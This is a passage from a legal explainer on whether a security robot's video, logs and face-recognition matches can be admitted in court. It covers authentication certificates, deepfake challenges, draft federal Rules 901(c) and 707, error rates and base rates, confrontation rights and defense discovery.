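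The Federal Court of Justice agreed that the recording broke data protection law, because the camera could have overwritten its footage at short intervals and saved a clip only after an impact. It still ruled the video admissible. The judges weighed the other driver's privacy against the claimant's need for proof, and noted that the collision had happened in plain view on a public road and that drivers must identify themselves after an accident anyway. The claimant could still be fined for making the recording.

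A robot that films throughout its patrol and keeps the video for weeks is closer to the unlawful dashcam than to the lawful alternative. The bystander in the garage case might still be able to use the robot's video in a German civil court. Germany's Federal Labor Court took a similar approach under the GDPR in 2023, when it allowed an employer to rely on video from an openly marked gate camera. Each EU country has its own rules of evidence, so the German cases are only a guide elsewhere.

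### Proving that the video is genuine

To authenticate a video under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The judge does not have to be convinced, and the other side can still tell the jury that the video is wrong.

The simplest way to authenticate the video is through testimony from a witness with knowledge, under Rule 901(b)(1). The bystander can watch the clip of the collision and say that it fairly shows what happened. Nobody can do this for the assault if the victim remembers nothing and the attacker does not testify.

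For such recordings, courts developed the "silent witness" theory, under which the video itself proves what happened if the process that made it was reliable. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), a camera filmed bank robbers after they had locked employees in a vault. A federal appeals court accepted the film because witnesses explained how the camera worked, who removed the film and how it was developed. Rule 901(b)(9) similarly allows evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result".

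Lawyers seem to rely on Rule 901(b)(9) less than its wording would suggest. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, found only 19 federal opinions that discussed authentication under the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two of them. Thirteen of the 19 also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, and the same person could often satisfy both rules by explaining how the system worked. An engineer who knows the robot could do this for the garage video.

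### The certificate

Since 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace that engineer's live testimony on authenticity. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the robot's video and event log. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data and normally depends on comparing hashes. The garage case needs a certificate under each rule, the first to show that the robot's system produces accurate recordings and the second to show that the file in court matches the one the robot stored.

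| What the certificates should state | Who can usually sign |
|---|---|
| How the cameras record and time-stamp video, and why the result is accurate | An engineer at the maker |
| The robot's serial number, software version and any faults that night | The maker's engineer or service technician |
| The difference between the robot's clock and a reliable time source | The person who measured it |
| When and how the export took place, with matching hashes for the stored file and the copy | The person who exported the file, or a forensic examiner |
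| Any gaps, compression, joined camera views or later processing | Whoever knows how the system handled that file |

A guard who downloaded the video can certify the export but probably not how the cameras work. The guard also cannot use a hash to match a compressed console copy to the robot's original, so the maker would have to supply the stored file or explain the compression.

The person who signs the certificate declares its contents true under penalty of perjury. The prosecutor must give the defense reasonable written notice before trial and make the certificate and the recording available for inspection. If the remote operator is in Colombia, a civil litigant would need a certificate signed in a way that exposes the operator to criminal penalties there if it is false.

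A certificate that only repeats the words of the rule is risky. One case in the *Texas Law Review* essay involved data on a UPS truck's movements, which is similar to a robot's position log. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat the data as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. In another case, a court in New York faulted a government certificate covering spreadsheets of encrypted messages because it did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable.

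Opposing parties can still challenge the robot's conclusions even when the certificate is good. Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that certification under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity, not reliability. The committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, deals with reliability separately in its draft Rule 707.

### The closest precedent

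Although *People v. Goldsmith* (2014) concerned a fixed traffic camera, it is probably the best guide to how a court would treat an unattended machine. An automated system in Inglewood, California, had photographed and filmed Carmen Goldsmith's car going through a red light, and no officer had seen it happen. A police investigator explained how the system worked, although a private company, Redflex, maintained it and stored the images.

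Goldsmith argued that the city needed a witness from Redflex. The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the investigator's testimony and the images themselves were enough. It also declined to set a higher standard for automated cameras. The city was helped by California's presumption that a printout accurately represents the images or data stored in a computer. If the other side produces evidence of an error, that presumption disappears, and the party offering the printout must prove that it is accurate.

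A prosecutor could use *Goldsmith* to argue that a trained guard company manager can authenticate the garage video without an engineer from the manufacturer. The argument is strong for the images, because the robot's camera records them in the same way as a fixed camera. It is weaker for the robot's position. A traffic camera films one intersection from a known spot, but a robot has to calculate where it is, and the manager may know how the console works without being able to explain that calculation.

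### Clocks, gaps and enhanced pictures

A wrong clock rarely keeps a video out of evidence, because a witness can tell the jury how far off it was. Problems are more likely when nobody measured the error or when two systems use different time zones. If the maker's server stores times in Coordinated Universal Time, 22:14 on a summer evening in New York becomes 02:14 the next day. A lawyer who doesn't explain the conversion may appear to be offering video from the wrong date.

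Gaps in a video invite accusations of tampering. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Las Vegas casino after a struggle with its security staff pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. He said the jolt proved that the casino had altered the footage, and that someone had added words he never said. According to the May meeting materials of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a police systems administrator swore that the department could not add anything to its recordings, and the casino's forensic analyst reported that its files were authentic. The judge watched the video, found no sign of alteration and rejected the claim. Even a brief jolt led to all this work, so a robot's operator would do well to explain known interruptions in the certificate before anyone asks.

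A robot with several wide-angle cameras may join their pictures into one panorama, and a person who crosses the seam between two cameras can appear twice, seem to be missing an arm or briefly vanish. Compression can also blur a quick movement or a small object in someone's hand. The safest exhibit is the separate native file from each camera, with the panorama used to help find the right moment.

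Enhancing video with AI is riskier because the software may add details that the camera never recorded. In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), Joshua Puloka faced murder charges over a shooting outside a bar near Seattle and claimed self-defense. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that a video producer had sharpened with a commercial AI program. The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that the program had created false detail.

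The trial judge in King County excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts require a new scientific method to be generally accepted by specialists in its field, and the defense had not shown that forensic video analysts accepted this one. The judge also found that the program used "opaque methods", that its output did not reliably show what happened, and that arguing over it could confuse jurors and lead to a "trial within a trial".

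*Puloka* is a trial court ruling and binds no other court, but its reasoning applies equally to a prosecutor who wants to sharpen a face in footage from a dark garage. Brightening the whole picture or enlarging part of it is usually unobjectionable if a witness can explain and repeat each step. The original should go into evidence either way. If the robot's camera uses AI to reduce noise before it saves the video, there may be no untouched original, which is a harder problem. The certificate should disclose any such processing.

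### Claims that the video is a deepfake

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or sound recording made with AI. Defendants can now claim that any inconvenient video is a deepfake, and existing law gives judges little specific guidance. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeals court rejected such a claim as speculation because the defendant had pointed to no evidence for it. In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), however, New York's highest court held by four votes to three that a family court should not have admitted videos that seemed to show an adult having sex with a child. The videos matched the furniture in the real room, but the majority reasoned that a good fake would match it too. It also noted that someone who had possession of the videos was technically skilled.

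That reasoning could make it harder to get robot footage admitted in New York. A site owner's testimony that "that is our garage" may not be enough, and the maker that stored the file certainly has technical skill. The dissenting judges objected that people would now have to disprove unsupported deepfake claims.

They preferred the approach in draft Rule 901(c), which the federal committee has been developing. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find this. If the party succeeds, the side offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. This standard is higher than Rule 901(a)'s, and testimony from a witness who recognizes the scene will not ordinarily meet it. The draft also applies to items with certificates.

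If the attacker in the garage case says only that "anyone could have faked this", his objection fails at the first step under the draft. He might get past that step if he shows that the prosecutor has a console copy but no native file, and that nobody can account for the file's first twelve days. The prosecutor would then need more than a certificate, perhaps the event log, testimony from the maker's engineer, and a fixed camera's footage of the assault from another angle. Examining the robot would also help, since the stored file should fit with the other recordings and log entries around it.

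The main argument against adopting the rule is that judges rarely need it. In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges, and 931 of them replied. Only 15 said a party in one of their cases had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen just one such challenge. Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 55% wanted new rules, compared with five of the 15 who had. This suggests that judges find the problem more manageable once they have faced it, though 15 judges are too few to show much.

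The survey also could not count fakes that nobody noticed. One judge told the researchers about an informant in Texas who gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case but gave no reason, and the docket contains no ruling on whether the evidence was genuine. The deception became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice.

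In May 2026, the committee decided an amendment was not warranted "at least for now" and kept the draft in reserve. It took up the question again in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images reliably. Devin Norder of Meta said people could no longer tell the output of recent models from authentic material.

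The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, had proposed listing facts that could support a challenge, including odd metadata, inconsistent time stamps, a missing native file and gaps in custody. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight listed items concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The export and custody steps after an incident are therefore more valuable, whether or not the rule is adopted.

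After the October meeting, Rule 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. Even if the committee revives the draft, it would need public comment and several more approvals, so it is unlikely to take effect before December 2029.

Waiting is risky if judges and jurors are bad at spotting fakes. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarizes a forthcoming article arguing that the evidence rules rely on an unstated assumption that people can tell real media from synthetic media well enough. The draft rule would not remove that weakness, because a judge would still decide whether to admit the video, but it would at least make the judge look at the file's history before a jury sees the video.

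### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal courts apply a rule more favorable to the prosecution, presuming that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, a statute required the party offering a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it had become burdensome, and the older common-law presumption replaced it.

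The Post Office scandal exposed the weakness of this approach. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on accounting data from Horizon, a faulty computer system. Defendants who said the shortfalls were software errors had little way to prove it because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error records. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in one step.

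The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to concentrate on evidence that software generates, rather than material that a device merely captures, such as a digital photograph. A reform on those lines would largely leave out the garage video but would cover "person down" and the face match. If only the maker held the robot's error logs, a defendant today would face much the same difficulty as the postmasters. Lawyers should check whether the law has changed since the review.

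### Prosecutions that used K5 footage

The public record contains very little about K5 footage in criminal trials. Knightscope has told investors that its robots helped a law enforcement agency obtain an arrest warrant for a sexual predator and helped a guard catch a thief in a store. Only the company has reported these cases, and it gives no defendant, court or case number, so nobody can check whether a prosecutor used the video.

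Police confirmed that they arrested a man in Mountain View, California, in April 2017 after he allegedly knocked over a K5 near Knightscope's headquarters. News reports covered the arrest but didn't describe a trial where jurors watched the robot's recording. The two convictions in the Serve case are better documented, but they involved a delivery robot.

Knightscope also publishes "Chronicles", stories in which its robots help solve crimes in a place called Sentinel Shores. They appear to be fiction rather than real cases that a lawyer could cite as precedent.

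## Getting the robot's own conclusions admitted in court

If the judge admits the garage video, jurors can watch the assault and decide for themselves what it shows. They can't evaluate a face match this way. The software turns each face into a string of numbers, measures how close two strings are and displays "match" if the result passes a threshold, so jurors see only the label. A certificate can prove that the robot produced the label, but not that the label is correct.

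This matters less when jurors can check the robot's label against the image themselves. A plate alert usually includes a picture of the plate, so anyone can compare the two. If "weapon detected" appears over a clear image of a gun, jurors hardly need the software, but if the image shows a dark shape in someone's hand, they have to trust the label. Face matches are the hardest to check because most people are poor at comparing photographs of strangers.

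Software can also give right answers for bad reasons. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes an image recognition system that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A "person down" detector that learned from pictures of brightly lit floors might have a similar flaw that nobody would notice until the robot patrolled a dark garage.

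### Why a machine's output is usually not hearsay

Most American courts that have considered the question hold that a machine's output is not hearsay, because hearsay has to come from a person. On that reasoning, the hearsay rule would not stop the guard from repeating what the robot reported.

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border Patrol agents arrested a man near the Mexican border, and he said he had still been on the Mexican side. An agent recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack, labeled with those coordinates, north of the border.

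The court held that the satellite image was not hearsay because a photograph contains no assertion. The tack amounted to an assertion that the spot lay at those coordinates, but no person had made it, because the program placed the tack automatically once someone typed in the numbers. If someone had placed and labeled the tack by hand, it would have been hearsay.

The judges recognized that a machine might malfunction or that someone might tamper with it. They said the authentication rules cover those problems, and the defendant hadn't objected on that ground. The jury could therefore rely on the tack without any witness explaining how accurately Google Earth places one. That was probably harmless for a mapping program that millions of people use, but the same reasoning applies to a face match from software that nobody outside its maker has tested.

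A robot's alert may also contain statements entered by people, such as a user's reason for putting someone on the watchlist or a remote analyst's note confirming a detection. The company may be able to get these admitted under the hearsay exception for routine business records, but it must first show that they meet the exception's requirements.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces his abstract, in which he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin argues that the existing hearsay exceptions would help judges separate good AI evidence from bad. The federal rules committee has taken a different view. Furman, its chair, writes that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination,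 which is impossible with an AI process. Some exceptions depend on whether a record is trustworthy and might suit a robot's alerts, but those based on human psychology, such as the one for things people blurt out in shock, would be of little use.

### One face match under Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony. Suppose prosecutors charge the detained man with the garage assault and offer the robot's face match to prove he was the attacker. If they call an expert, they must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each condition. The right-hand column shows how well testimony from a guard who only read the screen could meet them.

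| Rule 702 requires | What an expert would have to show | What the guard can offer |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified witness | Training or experience in face recognition | Training in using the console |
| (a) Specialized knowledge that helps the jury | What "match" means, and how often the software is wrong | The word "match", as it appeared on the screen |
| (b) Sufficient facts or data | The quality of the garage image and the watchlist photograph, and the length of the watchlist | The two pictures |
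| (c) Reliable principles and methods | Tests of this software, with known error rates | Nothing |
| (d) Reliable application to this case | That the tests resemble a dark garage filmed by a moving robot, with the same software version and settings | That the console seemed to be working |

For element (c), federal judges still use the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which include whether the method has been tested, its known error rate, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. A maker with good test results could meet this element. Element (d) is harder to meet for a security robot, because a low error rate on well-lit passport photographs is weak evidence of how accurately the robot identifies a face seen at an angle under a flickering garage light.

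The expert also has to understand the tool. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a patent case discussed by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a federal judge in Delaware excluded the testimony of a damages expert who relied on software that scored the importance of patents but could not explain how the software calculated the scores. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot. The Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, gave Copilot the same prompt several times and got a different figure each time. The court found no evidence in the record that Copilot was reliable.

 

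An engineer who testifies about the garage match should therefore rerun the saved images through the same software version and be ready to explain any change in the score.

The guard can testify to seeing a match on the screen and then detaining the man. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require technical knowledge, so the guard cannot testify that the software is reliable. The guard would also have difficulty identifying the man from the video in court. Courts generally allow such testimony only if the witness is better placed than the jury to recognize the person, and this guard had never met him before.

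But the prosecutor could offer the screen record with a certificate of authenticity and call the guard only to describe what happened next. Rule 702 would not clearly apply, because nobody would be giving an expert opinion. Furman describes the same problem with a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system. The result would depend heavily on the judge, who could still exclude the match because the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, or decide that the prosecutor is evading Rule 702.

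None of this matters much when a party offers the output for a reason other than to prove it correct. If the detained man sues, the guard company can use the match to explain why its guard stopped him. The video proves that the assault victim was on the ground, so he needs the score of 0.62 only to show that the software had registered something at 22:14. Both parties need to prove only that the software produced the output.

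### *People v. Hardy* and the general acceptance test

Several large states, including California and New York, test new scientific methods as the Washington court did in *Puloka*, by asking whether specialists generally accept them.

In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court considered ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that estimates where a gun was fired by comparing when the sound reached each one. The court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on general acceptance before admitting the evidence. It did not find the technology unreliable.

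*Hardy* is probably the closest appellate guide to a robot's alert, since ShotSpotter also uses software to draw a conclusion from sensor readings. Together with *Goldsmith*, the red-light camera case, it suggests that a California court could admit the garage video on a manager's testimony but require a full hearing on the face match.

Few courts have ruled on face recognition itself, partly because prosecutors usually treat a match as a lead and then call a person to identify the defendant. In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a New York trial judge wrote that face recognition could help police find suspects but did not produce results admissible at trial. Police had used the match only as a lead in that case, so the remark carries limited weight. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court stressed how new the technology was when it ordered prosecutors to disclose information about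 it. A 2024 Maryland statute lets prosecutors use a match to help obtain a warrant, with independent supporting evidence, but not to prove guilt at trial.

Appeals about plate readers have mostly concerned privacy. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), for example, the highest court in Massachusetts held that police did not need a warrant for plate readers on two bridges to Cape Cod. There are fewer disputes about accuracy when the picture of the plate survives, because a witness can read the plate from the picture and the prosecutor no longer needs the software's reading.

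### The attempt to write a federal rule

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold some machine-generated conclusions to the reliability standards that Rule 702 sets for expert witnesses. The version published in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would have to satisfy Rule 702 when a human witness gave it. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as a digital thermometer.

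The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had received more than 70 comments on its proposals by February 2026, and 59 of them addressed Rule 707. By its count, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was strongly in favor. It told the committee that prosecutors often introduce results from investigative tools through police officers who know how to operate the tools but not how they work. The ACLU wanted an expert in every case, because an opposing lawyer cannot question a document, and the documents often come from the company selling the tool. Furman reports that the New York City Bar Association also saw this as a current problem, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* similarly argues that parties should not be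 able to use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

Some opponents feared that the rule would exclude too much evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's examples of an exempt instrument, does not generate machine evidence. Another plaintiffs' lawyer worried about dashcam videos and electronic logs. The committee's reporter answered that the rule would cover only conclusions equivalent to expert opinion, not routine data. On that reading, the rule would not affect the robot's video or most of its event log.

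Others feared that the rule would let in too much evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that favors defendants in civil litigation, thought it would encourage parties to offer machine opinions without an expert. The reporter called this a misconception, since the existing rules already allow such opinions and the new one would make them harder to admit. That was the rule's purpose, but setting out how to admit AI evidence without an expert may still encourage lawyers to try.

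The remaining objection was timing. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to wait and see what problems arose, and NACDL's *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), on behalf of criminal defense lawyers, urged the committee to pause. A witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched the case law and found no case in which anyone tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. This is consistent with the ACLU's complaint, which was about investigative tools in general. Face recognition and plate readers were in use long before chatbots, and trial rulings on them often go unreported.

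### The redraft of May 2026

At its May 7, 2026 meeting, the committee preferred a redraft that replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence". The new definition covers systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The party offering the evidence would have to give reasonable notice and would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

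Under the committee's draft note, judges should usually exclude the output of software that nobody can explain, unless an expert shows how the system was trained and that tests found a low error rate. Scholars disagree about whether that is enough. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' summary of their article, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept good independent testing in place of a full explanation. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that a judge has to be able to follow the method itself. Feigenson and Carney's approach seems more practical for face recognition, where even the engineers cannot say why a pair of faces scored 0.91 rather than 0.85. But it works only if someone independent has tested the system, which Feigenson and Carney acknowledge has rarely happened with AI used in the justice system.

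The draft lets a party use an expert to satisfy the judge before trial and then present the output to jurors without one. The note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". An earlier version also told them not to assume it was unreliable, but the redraft dropped that.

The committee decided to consult technical experts in the fall rather than publish the redraft for comment. Lawyers for Civil Justice, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, asked the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test admitted AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Rule 707 was still an unadopted draft after the October 15 meeting in Boston. In May, Bloomberg Law had estimated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

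### The redraft and the garage case

If the redraft were law, the prosecutor could not introduce the face match with only the guard's testimony and a certificate. Matching a stranger's face against a database is work for an expert, so the rule would apply. The prosecutor would have to notify the defense and would almost certainly need someone from the maker to explain the software.

Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the training data represented the relevant population and whether tests resembled the conditions of the case. They should also consider what the system deletes, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and how much the other side has learned about how it works. A maker that has tested its software only on still photographs would struggle to show that its tests resembled the conditions of the case. One that discards scores below the match threshold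 would have to explain why, since those scores could show whether other people on the watchlist had matched almost as closely.

It is less clear whether the redraft would cover a label such as "person down". The rule applies only if a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same evidence, and anyone can see a man lying on the floor or read a license plate. A lawyer offering such a label could therefore argue that Rule 707 does not apply. The opponent could reply that the software reaches its answer in a way no ordinary witness does, and that a score of 0.62 is a technical measurement. The redraft does not settle this, a significant gap for security robots because many of their alerts concern things a person could recognize at a glance.

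### How often the software is wrong

The best independent figures for live face recognition come from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which tested a system used by police in London and South Wales and published the results in 2023. Volunteers walked past police cameras in public places. At the setting police normally used, the software detected 89% of the people it was supposed to find. It wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000 people on it, and one in 60,000 when it had 1,000.

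Error rates depend heavily on settings and software. In December 2025, the British government published the laboratory's test of another system, which searches a police database using still photographs. At a low threshold, the system produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. An average error rate could therefore badly understate the risk of a false match for the detained man.

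Plate readers misread few of the plates they scan, but misreads can make up a large share of their alerts. In an experiment that police in Vallejo, California, published in 2018, more than a third of the alerts were misreads, whether the reader was fixed or mounted on a patrol car. The patrol cars are the closest any of these tests came to a moving robot. Newer software is probably more accurate.

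New York police tried walk-through weapon scanners in the subway in 2024. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and turned up 12 knives and no guns, so about 9% of alerts revealed a weapon. Those scanners use electromagnetic sensors, unlike a robot that looks for guns with a camera. Camera-based software missed the gun in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025, and the school district blamed the gunman's position relative to the cameras.

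There appears to be no public, independent test of how well a moving security robot matches faces, reads plates, or detects weapons or a "person down". Movement could make the results worse through blur and changing angles, but a robot's eye-level cameras might capture faces better than a ceiling camera. Without a test, an expert can only guess which effect is larger.

### What a match can prove

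Even with a low error rate, most matches can be wrong if the software is looking for someone who rarely appears. Suppose 5,000 people a day pass a robot that wrongly matches 0.1% of them to someone on its watchlist, producing 5 false matches a day. If a person on the list passes once every ten days and the software detects such people 90% of the time, it makes an average of 0.09 true matches a day. About 1.8% of all matches (0.09 of 5.09) are then correct.

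The result depends heavily on the false match rate. The second and third rows below use the rates from the British street test, with everything else unchanged.

| False matches per passer-by | False matches a day | True matches a day | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.09 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 52% |

A lawyer should check what a maker's advertised error rate measures. Some rates count errors per comparison between two faces, but the robot compares each passer-by with everyone on the list. With 1,000 people on the list, an error rate of one in a million comparisons becomes roughly one in 1,000 passers-by, the rate in the top row of the table.

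Matches can be far more reliable where wanted people are more common. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. These are the force's own figures, but they are plausible because police choose where to put the cameras and use long lists of wanted people. Matches are likely to be less reliable in a private garage with a short list of banned visitors, because fewer of the people scanned will be on the list.

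Under the assumptions in the top row, a match alone cannot prove who attacked the victim, even by the civil standard of more likely than not. It can justify having a person compare the pictures and look for other evidence.

Other evidence can greatly change the probability that a match is right. Over 100 days, the robot in the top row produces 500 false matches and 9 true ones. Suppose parking records show that the matched person's car was in the garage at the time, as they would for all 9 true matches but only one in 100 of the false ones. That leaves 9 true matches and 5 false ones, so a match supported by these records is right about 64% of the time. This might be enough in a civil case, but it falls far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

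The calculation works only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first. A witness who picks the detained man out of a set of photographs adds less than it seems, because the software selected him for looking like the attacker and the same resemblance may be misleading the witness. A parking record, a phone's location or a fingerprint on the victim's car does not depend on his face.

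## How a defendant can test the robot's evidence

If prosecutors charge the detained man with the garage assault, his lawyer will have to question the people who ran the software that identified him or relied on it, because the software itself can't be cross-examined. The lawyer will also have to get the records that show how it produced the match. The Constitution gives the defendant a strong right to question witnesses, but his right to a private company's records is much weaker.

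### Why a machine is usually not a witness

The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine that person. This rule applies even if the judge thinks the statement is reliable. A statement is testimonial, roughly, if its main purpose was to establish facts for a later prosecution.

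The Confrontation Clause covers only hearsay, and most courts hold that hearsay has to come from a person. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) collects rulings that rejected confrontation claims about breath-test machines, blood analyzers, DNA results and Google Earth images. It includes *Goldsmith*, the red-light camera case. Dissenting in another California case, *People v. Lopez* (2012), Justice Goodwin Liu worried that machines would gradually bring back the practice the clause was meant to end, in which officials collected evidence out of court and used it in place of live witnesses.

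The case closest to a robot alert is *Commonwealth v. Weeden* (2023), in which Pennsylvania's highest court let prosecutors use a ShotSpotter gunshot report without calling anyone from the company, because the report's main purpose was to help police respond to a possible emergency. A "person down" alert has the same purpose. In *People v. Wakefield* (2019), a New York appeals court was more sympathetic to the defense and treated a DNA program's report as testimonial. The defendant still lost because the court decided that the statement was made by the program's creator, who had testified.

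### Where a person's statement comes in

The defendant has a stronger challenge when the prosecutor relies on a person's account of what the robot did. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn laboratory certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the defendant had a right to cross-examine the analysts who signed them. Two years later, in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico*, it held that a colleague from the same laboratory could not testify in place of the analyst who had certified a blood-alcohol result.

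Prosecutors then tried calling a substitute who gave an "independent opinion" based on the absent analyst's notes. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ruled this out in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). It held that if an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements, and they support the expert's opinion only if they are true, prosecutors are using them for their truth. The Court did not decide whether the notes in that case were testimonial, which a defendant must also establish.

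Three documents in the garage case raise this issue. The first is the certificate of authenticity. *Melendez-Diaz* did not bar certificates that only authenticate an existing record, so one that covers only the video and the log is probably safe. If the maker's engineer adds that the face match was accurate, that statement is testimony and the defense should object.

The second is any report that the maker's analyst writes for police after the arrest. The analyst would probably have to testify, and *Smith* would make it hard for a colleague to present the analyst's findings instead. But the colleague could rerun the analysis on the saved images and testify about the new result.

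The third is the remote operator's note. If the operator typed "man on floor, send help" at 22:19, a court would probably treat it as a request for help in an emergency, which is not testimonial. A note written for a detective the next morning is probably testimonial. If the operator is in Colombia and will not travel to testify, the prosecutor could be barred from using the second note but still be able to use the first.

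### What to request, and who has it

A lawyer who doesn't know what the software recorded can achieve little in cross-examination, so the detained man's lawyer should ask for these records by name.

| Record | What it could show | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Full event log for the patrol | Where the robot was and everything it detected | Maker |
| Candidate list with scores | Who else on the watchlist resembled the attacker | Maker, or police if they ran the search |
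| Alerts that nobody acted on | Whether staff had learned to distrust the software | Maker, remote staff |
| Threshold settings and changes | Whether someone had lowered the score needed for a match | Maker, guard company |
| Validation tests | Error rates in poor light and for people of his race | Maker |
| Known faults | Earlier false matches, bug reports and repairs | Maker, guard company |
| Edited images | Whether anyone cropped or brightened the face before the search | Whoever ran the search |

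Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the prosecution must disclose evidence that is favorable to the defendant and important enough to affect the outcome, including evidence that would discredit a prosecution witness. This duty covers evidence known to the police and others working on the government's behalf. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 also lets the defendant inspect documents and test results in the government's possession, custody or control if they are material to the defense. States have their own versions of this rule, and New Jersey's is broader than the federal one.

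Prosecutors' duties to disclose evidence do not normally cover a private maker's files. In *State v. Robertson* (2014), a New Jersey driver wanted repair records for the breath-test machine that police had used on him. The court held that prosecutors did not have to produce records held by the private company that maintained the machine, and that the driver should have subpoenaed those records himself.

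A federal court will enforce a subpoena to the robot's maker only if the defendant shows that the material is relevant and likely to be admissible, and that the request is specific. A request for the match scores that a particular robot recorded between 22:00 and 23:00 on a given date has a much better chance than one for "all data about the robot", which would probably fail. In a state case, the defendant's lawyer may also need help from a court in the maker's home state. That can take weeks, and the company may delete the data in the meantime under its retention policy.

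### Face recognition and the prosecution's team

A company or agency that helps police investigate can become part of the prosecution's team, and the prosecutor must then search its files too. *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) is the main case on this point for face recognition. In November 2019, a robber pistol-whipped an employee at a store in West New York, New Jersey, and took $8,950. The state's analysts found no match for an image from the store's camera but offered to try again with a better one. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective chose a still and returned Arteaga's photograph as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him out of sets of photographs, though only one had been there during the robbery.

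Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the software's name, source code and error rates, any edited copies of the image, the list of candidates and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two of them, the top candidates and the matched photograph with its score. The trial judge refused to order the rest, partly because the prosecution planned to rely on the two employees at trial, not the software.

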